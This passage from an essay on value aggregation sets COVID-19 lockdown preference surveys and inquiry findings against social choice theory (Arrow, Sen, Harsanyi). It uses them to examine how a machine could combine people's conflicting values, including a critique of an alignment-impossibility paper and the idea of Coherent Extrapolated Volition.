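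This agreement with the official figure is reassuring, but people differed widely around the average. Chorus and colleagues also fitted a model that sorted people into three groups with different weights. One group, a fifth of the sample, disliked the tax intensely and gave deaths no weight that the researchers could distinguish from zero. Another, 29 per cent, cared strongly about almost everything. The remaining 51 per cent cared about deaths and pressure on health workers as much as the average person, but much less about the other effects. Dividing each group's weight on deaths by its weight on the tax gives roughly €0.2 million, €3.5 million and €7.7 million per death respectively. The last figure is especially uncertain because that group's weight on the tax is small. A machine that used €2.3 million would not match the value for any of these groups.

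Older people were more common in the group that gave deaths little weight, although the virus was most dangerous to them. Highly educated women aged 66 to 74 would accept lasting income losses for 75 households per death prevented, compared with 131 for men aged 18 to 25 with little education. A machine that inferred people's views from their interests would probably have predicted the opposite. People's estimates of their own risk didn't predict their group either. Having an infected relative seemed to make people care more about deaths, though only 58 respondents had one.

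Some people may also object to the trade itself. Chorus and colleagues tested whether people disliked policies that combined lower taxes with more deaths more than their views of each effect separately would predict. Such a dislike would resemble the indignation Raz expected from someone offered money to leave her husband. In one version of the model, three-quarters of the sample showed this aversion and the other quarter favoured the combination. In simpler versions, only about a tenth showed it, so the experiment is weak evidence on this point.

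The survey also cannot determine whether to count deaths or years of life lost. An early draft gave separate numbers of deaths for people under 50, from 50 to 75 and over 75. Officials told the researchers that age was not relevant to the trade-offs they faced, so the researchers left age out of the final version.

Between 28 April and 8 May 2020, Belle and Cantarelli asked each of 1,500 adults in Italy to choose four times between situations that differed in the share of deaths avoided in the respondent's region (25, 50 or 75 per cent), the respondent's own loss of monthly income (25, 50 or 75 per cent) and the length of lockdown (one, two or three months). Raising the share of deaths avoided from 50 to 75 per cent increased the odds of choosing a situation by 45 per cent. Reducing the income loss from 50 to 25 per cent increased the odds by 59 per cent, and raising it from 50 to 75 per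 cent reduced them by 53 per cent. A lockdown of three months instead of two reduced the odds by only 8 per cent, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

Belle and Cantarelli conclude that respondents valued income more than lives, by a factor of 1.24 for improvements and 1.97 for losses. The difference for improvements could easily be due to chance. The ratios also compare percentage points, and the number of people in a percentage point of deaths depends on how many deaths are expected. A quarter of deaths is 100 people in a region expecting 400 deaths and 2,000 in a region expecting 8,000. Respondents were also weighing their own income against deaths that would nearly all be other people's. The Dutch and Italian results therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. A Portuguese experiment with 2,191 responses, *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a strong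 preference for avoiding deaths.

Every option in the Italian study included at least a month of lockdown, so the experiment measured how much people already living under lockdown minded another month of it. It did not measure how much they valued being free of lockdown altogether, so the results also don't show that people hardly cared about liberty.

Preferences also depend on what people have just read. In a project listed by the Economics Observatory, Shaun Hargreaves Heap and colleagues planned to show people in the United Kingdom and the United States four pairs of policies that varied in seven ways, and to test the effect of giving them information about health and the economy. According to Belle and Cantarelli's summary of a 2020 survey experiment by the same group in both countries, people strongly preferred health to wealth, but their priorities changed depending on whether they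 had seen estimates of deaths or of lost income. Both kinds of information are relevant, and a machine consulting the public would have to decide how to present them.

### When the majority restricts the minority

By September 2021, most German adults had been vaccinated, and the government could exempt some people from the rules. For *Trading Liberties* (2023), Hartmann, Humphreys and colleagues surveyed 10,525 people that month. They asked respondents to imagine the pandemic getting moderately, sharply or dramatically worse, with intensive care beds 80, 90 or 100 per cent full. Respondents then compared proposals that varied in strictness, from masks alone to wide limits on movement, and in who was exempt. The rules could apply to everyone, exempt vaccinated and recovered people, or also exempt people with a negative test.

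On average, people wanted stricter rules when the situation was worse. When it worsened moderately, the average preference was about halfway between masks alone and additional limits on social events. When it worsened dramatically, the average preference was about halfway between limits on events and limits on movement. Even then, people were divided over how strict the rules should be, and only about 40 per cent preferred the strictest proposals to the middle ones.

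The division between vaccinated and unvaccinated people was much larger. Vaccinated people strongly supported strict measures in a severe outbreak, especially if they were exempt. The typical unvaccinated person preferred the weakest rules, with the most exemptions, however bad the outbreak became. Stricter rules increased trust in the government on average but reduced it among the unvaccinated at every level of severity.

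People lose little by supporting restrictions that apply only to others, so the majority's view may partly reflect self-interest. It may also reflect a belief that vaccinated people are less likely to fall seriously ill or infect others, which would be a good reason to exempt them. Hartmann and colleagues can't separate these motives, because they told respondents how bad the outbreak was but not what each rule would achieve. An unvaccinated respondent who opposed every restriction may have cared less about deaths, cared more about liberty, or doubted that the restrictions worked.

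The Dutch experiment is more informative here because it specified the effects of each policy. If its respondents accepted those figures, they disagreed about how much the effects mattered. The experiment also suggests that better policy design can win over some opponents. In one example, the model predicted that 54 per cent of people would choose one exit strategy over another. Reducing that strategy's lasting mental injuries from 200,000 to 20,000 raised predicted support to 70 per cent. Charging each household another €250 to pay for this lowered support only to 69 per cent, which would still leave 31 per cent living under a policy they had not chosen.

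Different kinds of liberty may need separate weights. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Katrin Schmelz that found more opposition to a compulsory contact-tracing app than to restrictions on movement. A machine that scored liberty by how far people could travel would have missed this stronger opposition to the app.

### What the lockdowns achieved

The imaginary lockdown prevented exactly 100,000 deaths, but estimates for real lockdowns vary widely. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that restrictions in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke later combined the results of other studies and concluded that the lockdowns of spring 2020 had reduced Covid deaths by only about 3 per cent. Critics objected to their choice of studies and their broad definition of a lockdown.

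Much of the difference comes from the baseline each team used. Flaxman and colleagues compared real events with a model in which people went on mixing as they had before the pandemic. Herby and colleagues compared strict policies with milder ones, under which many people were already keeping their distance. Neither comparison is wrong, but the larger figure is a poor guide to what a legal order adds once people are frightened, as the smaller one is to what would happen if nobody changed their behaviour.

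Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied this voluntary change in the United States by using phone data to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 points of the fall. People who oppose lockdowns often cite this result as evidence that the orders saved few lives. It also implies that the orders caused little of the economic damage, since most customers would have stayed away anyway.

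Suppose that the order itself accounts for only a fifth of both effects in the imaginary country, so that it prevents 20,000 deaths and costs $100 billion. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $200 billion and the order still passes. If it is valued at $800,000, the benefit is $16 billion and the order still fails. But the two effects need not shrink by the same proportion. An order that closes quiet shops may do a lot of economic damage and prevent few infections, while one that closes crowded nightclubs may do little damage and prevent many. Research could help a government tell such orders apart.

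If the lockdown costs $500 billion and each death prevented is valued at $10 million, it is worth its cost as long as it prevents more than 50,000 deaths. If each is valued at $800,000, it has to prevent more than 625,000. Supporters of both methods would agree on what to do if good evidence showed that the lockdown would prevent 10,000 deaths, or a million. If the number were between 50,000 and 625,000, they could still disagree about the lockdown even if they agreed on every fact.

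People also disagree about what to do before the evidence arrives. Someone who wants to act early against an unknown virus and someone who wants proof before closing schools may agree on how dangerous the virus is but disagree about whether it would be worse to act needlessly or too late.

### The official verdicts

Two national inquiries have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about lockdowns. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (November 2025), the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier. Modelling cited by the Inquiry suggests that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. New Zealand's Royal Commission reported in March 2026 on the later part of that country's response. It found that Auckland's last lockdown went on longer than needed, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's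 response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026).

Acting earlier might partly avoid the need to weigh lives against liberty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks that if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. If so, acting earlier would have been better for both health and liberty, and people who value a death in either way would favour it. Researchers writing for PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, make a similar case for eliminating a virus at least as severe as Covid instead of letting it spread. New Zealand's Royal Commission, in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), credits elimination with saving many lives and notes that the country spent less time in lockdown than many others. Elimination was easier there than in most places because New Zealand is a group of remote islands.

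The Inquiry also rejects the criticism that Britain's four governments were wrong to impose the March lockdown at all, reasoning that they had clear advice to act and that the alternative was an "unacceptable loss of life". Modelling can estimate the deaths, but calling them unacceptable requires a judgement about what else mattered. The Inquiry left the economic response, children and the wider effects on society to other parts of its work, so this verdict could not rest on a full account of the harm the lockdown did.

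An opinion article in UnHerd (2025), a British online magazine, goes further and accuses the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. If that research is right that the orders achieved little, the figure of 23,000 may be too high. But a small average effect would not by itself refute the figure, because the Inquiry was also asking about timing, and a week can matter a great deal when infections are doubling every few days.

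New Zealand's commissioners were considering a different decision. Their report covers February 2021 to October 2022, when vaccines were arriving and more transmissible variants were making elimination impossible. Britain had to decide in March 2020 when to start a lockdown, with no vaccine and too few tests, whereas New Zealand had to decide in late 2021 when to end Auckland's. Someone could consistently think that Britain started too late and Auckland stopped too late. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* takes a similar view of Australia's response, crediting the early measures with saving lives but finding that parts of the later response stayed too cautious and gave too little consideration to wider harms.

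The Royal Commission's verdict on New Zealand was also milder than some of the headlines. It found the decisions considered and appropriate on the whole, though slow to adapt to later variants. According to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*, the commissioners thought Auckland's 107-day lockdown could probably have ended somewhat sooner if ministers had prepared a new strategy earlier. They added that even with more data or a different process, ministers might have made much the same decisions, because letting Delta spread would also have done economic and social harm.

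Both inquiries found gaps that would have made any calculation harder. New Zealand's Treasury did not give ministers regional figures on the economic effects of regional lockdowns. Nobody counted the people affected by employers' own vaccine rules, and ministers wrongly expected that workers who left their jobs over the official mandates would return afterwards. In Britain, the government's scientific advisers worked without clearly stated objectives. A machine could have processed their data faster, but it would also have needed clearly stated objectives before it could recommend anything.

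Politicians on opposing sides have found support in the New Zealand report. Simeon Brown, the health minister, said it confirmed that the previous government had kept Auckland locked down longer than required. He was referring to the strictest level of lockdown, which Auckland left five days later than the health chief advised according to The Spinoff, or six according to 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026). Chris Hipkins, who had been the minister in charge of the response, said the report showed that the decisions were sound. Brown's New Zealand National Party, in *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (2026), also pointed to a former minister's admission that by the end of 2021 the health benefits of lockdowns did not "emphatically outweigh" the costs. The benefits could still have been slightly larger than the costs.

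The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) accepts all 63 recommendations from the inquiry's two phases in some form, but only 21 in full. In a future pandemic, ministers will have to publish, within five working days, the advice behind any major decision that affects individual rights. Critics could then check whether ministers had rejected their advisers' account of the facts or accepted it and weighed the consequences differently.

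## Adding up people's welfare: what the theorems prove and what they leave open

Even if everyone agreed on the facts about a pandemic, and a machine knew exactly how each person ranked the possible responses, the machine would still need a rule for combining those rankings into one. Social choice theorists study such rules, usually by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and working out which rules, if any, meet them all.

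### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a town can respond to an outbreak with strict rules, mild rules or no rules. Gustav, who has weak lungs, wants strict rules, or failing that, mild ones. Hana wants mild rules, which would reassure the customers at her bar, and dreads strict ones. Ivo thinks mild rules are pointless. He wants no rules, but if there must be some, he wants them strict enough to end the outbreak quickly.

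| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustav | Strict | Mild | None |
| Hana | Mild | None | Strict |
| Ivo | None | Strict | Mild |

Strict rules beat mild ones by two votes to one, mild rules beat none, and no rules beat strict ones. The majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three owners of the yard.

Perhaps a cleverer rule would do better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits how much better it could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

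1. The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties but never with a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
4. No one person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when two or more people choose among three or more options.

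One proof also uses the circle. A group is decisive if the rule always follows it when its members agree. By the third condition, everyone together is decisive. Suppose Gustav and Hana are decisive as a pair. Both prefer mild rules to none, so the town's ranking must put mild above none. It must also compare strict rules with none. If it puts strict higher, Gustav has prevailed alone, since the other two prefer no rules. If it doesn't, it must also put mild above strict, because it puts mild above none, and Hana has prevailed alone. By the fifth condition, whoever prevailed will do so again whenever opinion on those two options divides in the same way. A further step extends that person's power to every pair of options. Repeating this reasoning shrinks any decisive group to one person, who is a dictator.

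A workable rule must therefore give up one of the conditions or use more information than rankings. The first condition is often unnecessary. Ivo causes the circle because he ranks the middle option last. If he ranked mild rules second, they would beat both alternatives. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of people never goes in a circle if the options lie along one line, such as strictness, and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite point. This is encouraging for disputes about strictness alone, but pandemic policies also differ in who pays and who is exempt. Sen notes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) that majority voting is especially unreliable for dividing things up. When three people share out a sum of money, two can always outvote the third and take that person's share.

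The Borda count gives up the fifth condition. Suppose three people rank four options, with four points for a first place and one for a last. One person ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first person pretends to like B least, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though everyone still ranks A and B in the same order as before. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that, with three or more possible winners, every voting rule that picks a single winner without chance or a dictator sometimes rewards this kind of lying. A machine that learned from people's stated rankings would give them a reason to misstate their preferences.

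Weakening the second condition doesn't help much. Gibbard showed that if the group's preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, every rule that meets the other conditions gives a veto to each member of some set of people.

A better way out is to collect more information by having people grade the options. The town then ranks each option by its middle grade. Gustav calls strict rules excellent, mild rules good and no rules terrible. Hana calls mild rules excellent, no rules good and strict rules poor. Ivo calls no rules acceptable, strict rules poor and mild rules terrible. The middle grades are good for mild rules, acceptable for no rules and poor for strict rules, so the ranking no longer goes in a circle. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good", so it already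 relies on a weak comparison between them.

Arrow's framework leaves out comparisons of welfare between people, along with the strength of their preferences. Without rules, Gustav's life might be at risk, while mild rules might only irritate Ivo, but their rankings would be the same if the stakes were reversed. Likewise, someone who knew only that Peter wanted to keep some money and Paul wanted to receive it could not tell which of them was richer.

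Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately is not enough to escape the theorem. Knowing that Gustav's preference for mild rules over none is three times as strong as his preference for strict rules over mild ones doesn't help, because that comparison involves three options and the fifth condition allows the rule to look at only two at a time. The machine needs to compare people with one another, but knowing who would be worse off than whom is enough. It could then follow the Rawlsian rule of looking only at the worst-off person, which meets all five conditions once they are reworded for welfare levels.

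Arrow proved that nobody can reliably construct collective welfare from rankings alone, not that the idea itself is meaningless. His result is a serious problem for Altman's hope of learning everyone's "collective value preference" by asking people what they prefer. Sen adds that impossibility results are bound to lie close to useful ones, because a theorist who wants to single out one rule adds conditions until only one rule survives, and one more condition would eliminate that rule too.

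### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Arrow left out comparisons between people because he thought they had no meaning. Many economists had come to agree with Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". The yard example assumed that a point of welfare means the same for Ana as for Ben. If Robbins was right, the machine cannot establish this.

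This assumption can change which option wins. When everyone's points counted equally, the playground scored 22 and the garden 20. If each of Ana's points is worth two of anyone else's, the garden scores 29 and the playground 26. Ana would make the same choices in both cases, so the machine could not tell which was true by watching her.

Sen thinks Robbins and Arrow demanded too much precision. We don't need an exact scale to say that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than the emperor Nero gained in enjoyment. Sen calls this partial comparability. In the yard, moving from the vacant lot to the playground costs Ana 1 point and gives Ben and Chloe 8 between them, so the playground is an improvement unless one of Ana's points is worth more than eight of theirs. The choice between the playground and the garden is harder. Compared with the garden, the playground would leave Ana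 5 points worse off and the others 7 points better off, so it is better only if one of her points is worth less than 1.4 of theirs. A machine with a rough estimate of how their points compare could rule out leaving the lot vacant, but might not be able to choose between the playground and the garden.

Many public decisions may resemble the first comparison, in which the losses on one side are obviously much larger. Disputed decisions are more likely to resemble the second. Hana's bar matters a great deal to her, as Gustav's safety does to him, and a modest error in comparing the two could reverse the machine's choice.

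The result also depends on what the machine compares. Asking people how they feel can give the wrong answer about who is worse off, and a machine that relied on their answers could send doctors to people who need them less. In data from Bengal in 1944, just after a famine, Sen found that widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", whereas widowers often did. People in Indian states with the worst schools and health care tend to report the least illness, while people in Kerala, which has some of the best, report the most.

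Sen prefers to compare capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. This avoids a further problem with adding up enjoyment. If a disability makes it harder for someone to turn income into enjoyment, a machine maximising total enjoyment would give that person less money, since the same money would produce more enjoyment for others. Comparing capabilities would instead identify the disability as a disadvantage to make up for. But somebody has to decide which capabilities matter and how much, which raises the same dispute as deciding what belongs on an objective list. Sen accepts that the resulting comparisons will often be only partial.

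The way welfare can be compared also limits which rules the machine can use. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) sets out the main results, all of which keep Arrow's conditions, adapted to welfare scores.

| What the machine can compare | Rules it can use |
|---|---|
| Only who is better off than whom | The welfare of the worst-off person, if the rule treats people alike and gives those with less at least as much weight |
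| Only who gains or loses more | A weighted sum, or a plain sum if the rule treats people alike |
| Both | A wider range, but still with limits on how it treats inequality |

Even in the last case, where the scores show levels and gaps but have no fixed zero or unit size, the machine is surprisingly restricted. Suppose it ranks two people with 10 points each as equal to a pair with 8 and 14, so that one person's loss of 2 is balanced by the other's gain of 4. It must then also rank 6 and 18 as equal to 10 and 10. It can't treat the second exchange as worse because the gap between the two people is too wide. Nor can it take account of whether everyone is desperately poor or very rich, since adding the same amount to every score changes none of the comparisons. To do either, it would need some fixed point, such as a level below which a life goes badly, and people disagree about where that is.

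### One can of cola and two busybodies

Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) identified another conflict, between giving people what they all want and leaving each person in charge of some private matter. "Paretian" refers to the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Better comparisons of people's welfare would not remove this conflict.

Suppose Emil, who loves cola, and Ines, who campaigns against sugar, have one can of cola between them. Either of them can drink it, or they can pour it away. Ines would most like to pour it away. If somebody must drink it, she would rather drink it herself than let Emil damage his health. Emil would most like Ines to drink it, because he thinks it would do her good to learn how enjoyable cola is. His second choice is to drink it himself, and his last is to pour it away, because he hates the idea of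 wasting it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Nobody drinks it | Ines drinks it | Emil drinks it |
| Emil | Ines drinks it | Emil drinks it | Nobody drinks it |

Under a modest principle of liberty, each of them decides whether to drink the can or waste it.

1. Ines decides between drinking the can and pouring it away, so "nobody" ranks above "Ines".
2. Emil decides between drinking it and pouring it away, so "Emil" ranks above "nobody".
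3. Both of them prefer "Ines" to "Emil", so "Ines" ranks above "Emil".

Each option now ranks below another, so the machine cannot choose any of them without breaking one of the principles. Sen's own example, as Econlib retells it, involved a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

An optimising machine would break the principle of liberty. If it adds up the two people's satisfaction with each outcome, it will never let Emil drink the can, because both of them give a higher score to Ines drinking it. It will either make Ines drink it or pour it away against Emil's wishes. As long as both people count for something, changing their weights affects only whose freedom the machine overrides. Comparing welfare between people, which gets around Arrow's theorem, doesn't help here. Sen points out that Emil's claim to decide what he drinks doesn't depend on whether he feels more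 strongly about it than Ines does.

One response is to let them make a deal. Ines could promise to drink the cola if Emil promises to leave it alone. Both would prefer this to Emil drinking it, and neither would be forced. This works well for two people and one can, if they keep their promises, but it would be hard to arrange between every campaigner and every drinker in a country. The outcome can also depend on who reaches the can first. If Ines does, she will drink it to keep it from Emil, and both will be happier than if he had.

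Robert Nozick and other critics argue that Sen misdescribes rights. In their view, Emil's right to drink cola is control over what he does, and does not require society to rank outcomes in any particular way. If Emil drinks the can, he has used his right, even though both of them would have preferred something else. Sen agrees that control matters, but thinks liberty also includes people getting what they choose in their own lives. On either account, a machine that evaluates only outcomes leaves out something many people value.

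The simplest remedy is to ignore meddlesome preferences. The conflict arises only because Ines and Emil each care what the other drinks. Without those wishes, the machine could respect both their choices. Ignoring such preferences seems right for private matters such as whether people sleep on their backs or their stomachs, an example in Sen's 1970 abstract. But the machine would need a way to tell meddling from legitimate concern. Gustav's wish that an infected neighbour would stay at home concerns his own lungs as well as the neighbour's behaviour. Ines may say that she too has a stake, because she helps to pay Emil's medical bills.

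According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can conflict with unanimity even when the theory lets people describe the options in their own ways. For example, Emil may see a can of cola as a treat, while Ines may see it as a cause of diabetes.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The strongest mathematical argument for adding up welfare comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, starts from choices that involve risk. The theorem, as Mongin (1994) states it, has three assumptions. Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, meaning that person's score for each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. The planner, or in this case the machine, does the same with a score of its own. And if every person is indifferent between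 two gambles, so is the machine. It follows that the machine's score must be a weighted sum of people's scores, plus a constant:

machine's score = *a* × Gustav's score + *b* × Hana's score + … + constant

Two coin tosses show why. In the first, heads gives Gustav and Hana 10 points each and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives 10 points to Gustav alone and tails gives 10 to Hana alone. Each of them has an even chance of 10 points in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and the machine must be too. Since the machine also values a gamble at the average of its outcomes, and we can set its score for nobody gaining at zero, we get:

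value of both gaining = value of Gustav gaining + value of Hana gaining

So the machine has to add up people's welfare. A similar argument shows that it must count 5 points for Gustav as half as valuable as 10, because he is indifferent between getting 5 for certain and having a 50% chance of getting 10.

This result is remarkable because none of the assumptions is about adding up people's welfare. But someone who cares about equality may reject the conclusion by rejecting the indifference between the two coin tosses, since the first always leaves Gustav and Hana equal and the second always leaves one worse off than the other. The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. If one dose of medicine would do equal good for either of two patients, Harsanyi's machine would rank tossing a coin no higher than simply picking a patient, although the coin toss seems fairer. A defender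 can reply that adding welfare already favours fairly equal incomes, since an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person. That answers many worries about unequal incomes but doesn't explain why the coin toss seems fairer.

The theorem also leaves the weights open, and as stated it even permits weights of zero or less. If the machine must also favour any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, the weights must all be positive, but their sizes are still undetermined. Gustav's scores describe only which gambles he would accept. Multiplying them all by ten describes the same choices, and the machine could cancel the change by dividing his weight by ten. Giving people equal weight therefore requires a way to compare a point on one person's scale with a point on another's, which is the old problem of comparing welfare between people. In the yard, the choice between the garden and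 the playground still depends on whether Ana's weight is above or below 1.4. Economists could all accept the theorem and still disagree about how much a poor drinker's losses should count.

Harsanyi held that the weights could have an objective basis if enough was known about the individuals, and would otherwise depend on value judgements. He had also argued in 1953 that an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society. This person would choose the society with the highest average welfare, which gives everyone equal weight, but would first have to compare being Gustav with being Hana.

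Sen's more basic criticism was that the scores may not measure welfare at all. Suppose Hana is indifferent between a certain €400 and an even chance of €1,000 or nothing. Her score for €400 is then half her score for €1,000. The first €400 might really do her as much good as the next €600, or she might just dislike risk, in which case the machine would be adding up attitudes to gambling. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer a partial defence of Harsanyi. They start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and assume that it can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This connects Harsanyi's scores to welfare, but only for those who already accept that amounts of welfare can be added.

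The philosopher John Broome suggests a different source for the scale. On his view, ethical judgements help to fix the units, because calling one benefit larger than another partly means that it would be better to bring it about. Nebel disagrees and prefers the view that people's welfare can be compared independently of such judgements. If Broome is right, designers cannot measure everybody's welfare before making any ethical judgements, because the measurement already depends on some.

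### Agreement for opposed reasons

The odds in Harsanyi's coin tosses are known, but people in a real outbreak disagree about the odds and may support the same policy because they expect opposite outcomes.

Suppose the town proposes to turn Hana's bar into a testing centre for a fixed fee. In a severe outbreak, the centre protects Gustav, but the work costs Hana far more than the fee. In a mild one, Hana earns the fee for little work, while Gustav pays higher taxes for a centre he didn't need.

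| | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Gustav | +10 | −10 |
| Hana | −10 | +10 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Gustav thinks the outbreak is 90 per cent likely to be severe, and Hana thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Their expected gains are:

Gustav: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

Hana: 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8

Both vote for the centre, so it seems to be an improvement for everyone, but the 16 points they expect to gain between them come entirely from their disagreement about how likely the outbreak is to be severe. If they agreed on any probability *p* that it would be severe, Gustav would expect to gain 20*p* − 10 and Hana would expect to gain 10 − 20*p*, which always add up to zero. In effect, they are betting against each other, and one of them will lose.

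The policy could even be certain to do harm. If setting up the centre took another point of welfare from each of them, their total welfare would fall by 2 however the outbreak turned out, yet each would still expect to gain 7. A machine that followed unanimous preferences would open the centre, but a machine that maximised total welfare would not, whichever probability it used. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

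One objection to overruling Gustav and Hana is that each has thought about the matter and wants the centre. Adults are generally free to make bets that others think foolish, which is a good reason to leave a private bet alone but a weaker reason to spend public money. The machine could first tell each of them what the other believes and why. If they then settled on even odds, neither would expect to gain anything, and both would lose their enthusiasm.

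Two voters can support the same policy for different reasons and both get what they want. One may support a drinks tax because it reduces tooth decay, and the other because it pays for schools. The difference becomes a problem when their reasons depend on incompatible predictions. If one voter supports Germany's tax because she expects it to end sales of sugary drinks, and another because he expects it to raise revenue, they cannot both be right. A survey that asked only whether people approved of the tax would count them as agreeing.

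### When no action is acceptable to everyone

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model serving several groups cannot, even in principle, achieve "universal moral alignment", which means taking only actions that every group accepts. They argue that this holds however much data or computing power the developers have. Their argument relies only on whether each group finds each possible action in a situation acceptable, so it doesn't require adding up welfare.

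Their first proposition assumes that each group has a consistent set of judgements, that at least two groups disagree about at least one action in one situation, and that every action the model takes is acceptable to at least one group. They include the third assumption so that the model cannot avoid the disagreement by refusing to do anything useful.

The impossibility does not follow from these assumptions. Suppose Gustav and Hana are discussing what to do about bars.

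| | Gustav | Hana |
|---|---|---|
| Close every bar | Accepts | Rejects |
| Leave bars alone | Rejects | Accepts |
| Allow outdoor tables only | Accepts | Accepts |

Their judgements are consistent, they disagree about two of the three actions, and outdoor tables are a real policy rather than a refusal to choose, so a machine that chooses that policy satisfies both of them. To prove the impossibility, Habib and colleagues need the stronger assumption that in some situation no action is acceptable to every group. They come close to saying this when they write that the overlap "may be empty", but disagreement about one action doesn't make it empty. With the stronger assumption, the proposition is true but almost immediate, since a machine can't choose an action that everyone accepts if none exists.

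A group may have no option that everyone accepts, even if every two members could agree on one. Suppose Gustav, Hana and Ivo each accept their first and second choices for the town. Gustav and Hana both accept mild rules, Hana and Ivo both accept no rules, and Gustav and Ivo both accept strict rules, but no option is acceptable to all three. Adding people can therefore remove the last shared option, which is a difficulty for a machine meant to serve everybody.

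Habib and colleagues also consider groups that each accept only their own favourite action. They claim that a machine maximising welfare would give each favourite an equal chance, and so would sometimes do what each group rejects. But if a group's welfare is 1 when it gets its favourite and 0 otherwise, the expected total is 1 whatever the chances, so always choosing the first group's favourite does as well as an equal lottery. The lottery may be fairer, but the machine would need a principle of fairness to choose it. Like the owners of the yard, the groups might also accept a lottery as a procedure even if they disliked the result.

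Their last proposition is more informative because it allows for degrees of approval. Each group values its own favourite at 1 and everything else at a lower amount *e*. It is satisfied if the expected value of what the machine does is at least *t*. With *N* groups and an equal chance for each favourite, every group expects:

1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *e* = *e* + (1 − *e*)/*N*

This falls below *t* when *N* is greater than (1 − *e*)/(*t* − *e*). Suppose each group values the other groups' favourites at 0.2 (*e*) and needs 0.5 (*t*) to be satisfied. The limit is then 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so the lottery can't satisfy the groups if there are three or more.

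| Number of groups | Expected value for each | Satisfied at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.47 | No |
| 4 | 0.40 | No |

Changing the odds would not satisfy all three groups. To reach 0.5, a group needs at least a 37.5 per cent chance of getting its favourite, and three such chances add up to more than 100 per cent. The machine could satisfy two of the groups by tossing a coin between their favourites, but this would leave the third below 0.5.

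The result depends on how much the groups tolerate one another's choices. If each valued the others' favourites at 0.4 instead of 0.2, an equal lottery would satisfy up to six groups, and at 0.5 it would satisfy any number. Habib and colleagues also claim that a single group with sharp preferences is enough to make universal alignment impossible. This claim is too strong, because the other groups may be willing to accept that group's favourite.

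The calculation also assumes that each group gives a low value to everything except its own favourite, which rules out a good compromise. If someone thought of a new action that all three groups valued at 0.6, the machine could satisfy everyone without a lottery. The usual way of collecting preferences may also hide such a compromise, because a person who compares two answers has to pick a winner, even if both are acceptable or neither is. Habib and colleagues sensibly recommend also asking people which options they could accept and which they would veto.

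## Whether greater intelligence would end the disagreement

The theorems about combining preferences take what people want as given, but a very intelligent adviser might change what people want by correcting their mistakes. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, sets out this hope before rejecting most of it. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Others reason badly from principles they share and would see the error once somebody pointed it out. A superintelligent adviser could correct both kinds of mistake and might also be better at moral philosophy than any human, so people who listened to it might come to want much the same things.

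Greater intelligence would probably end part of the dispute over lockdowns, because some people disagree only about how many deaths a lockdown prevents. But others would still disagree about whether preventing a death is worth $10 million or $800,000. Greater intelligence would end that disagreement only if at least one of these valuations is a mistake that better thinking would reveal.

### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

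*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes the best-known design that relies on this hope. A superintelligent machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agree. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The machine predicts that this hope will grow and that the later Fred would be horrified at the killing, so it leaves the killing out of his extrapolated wishes.

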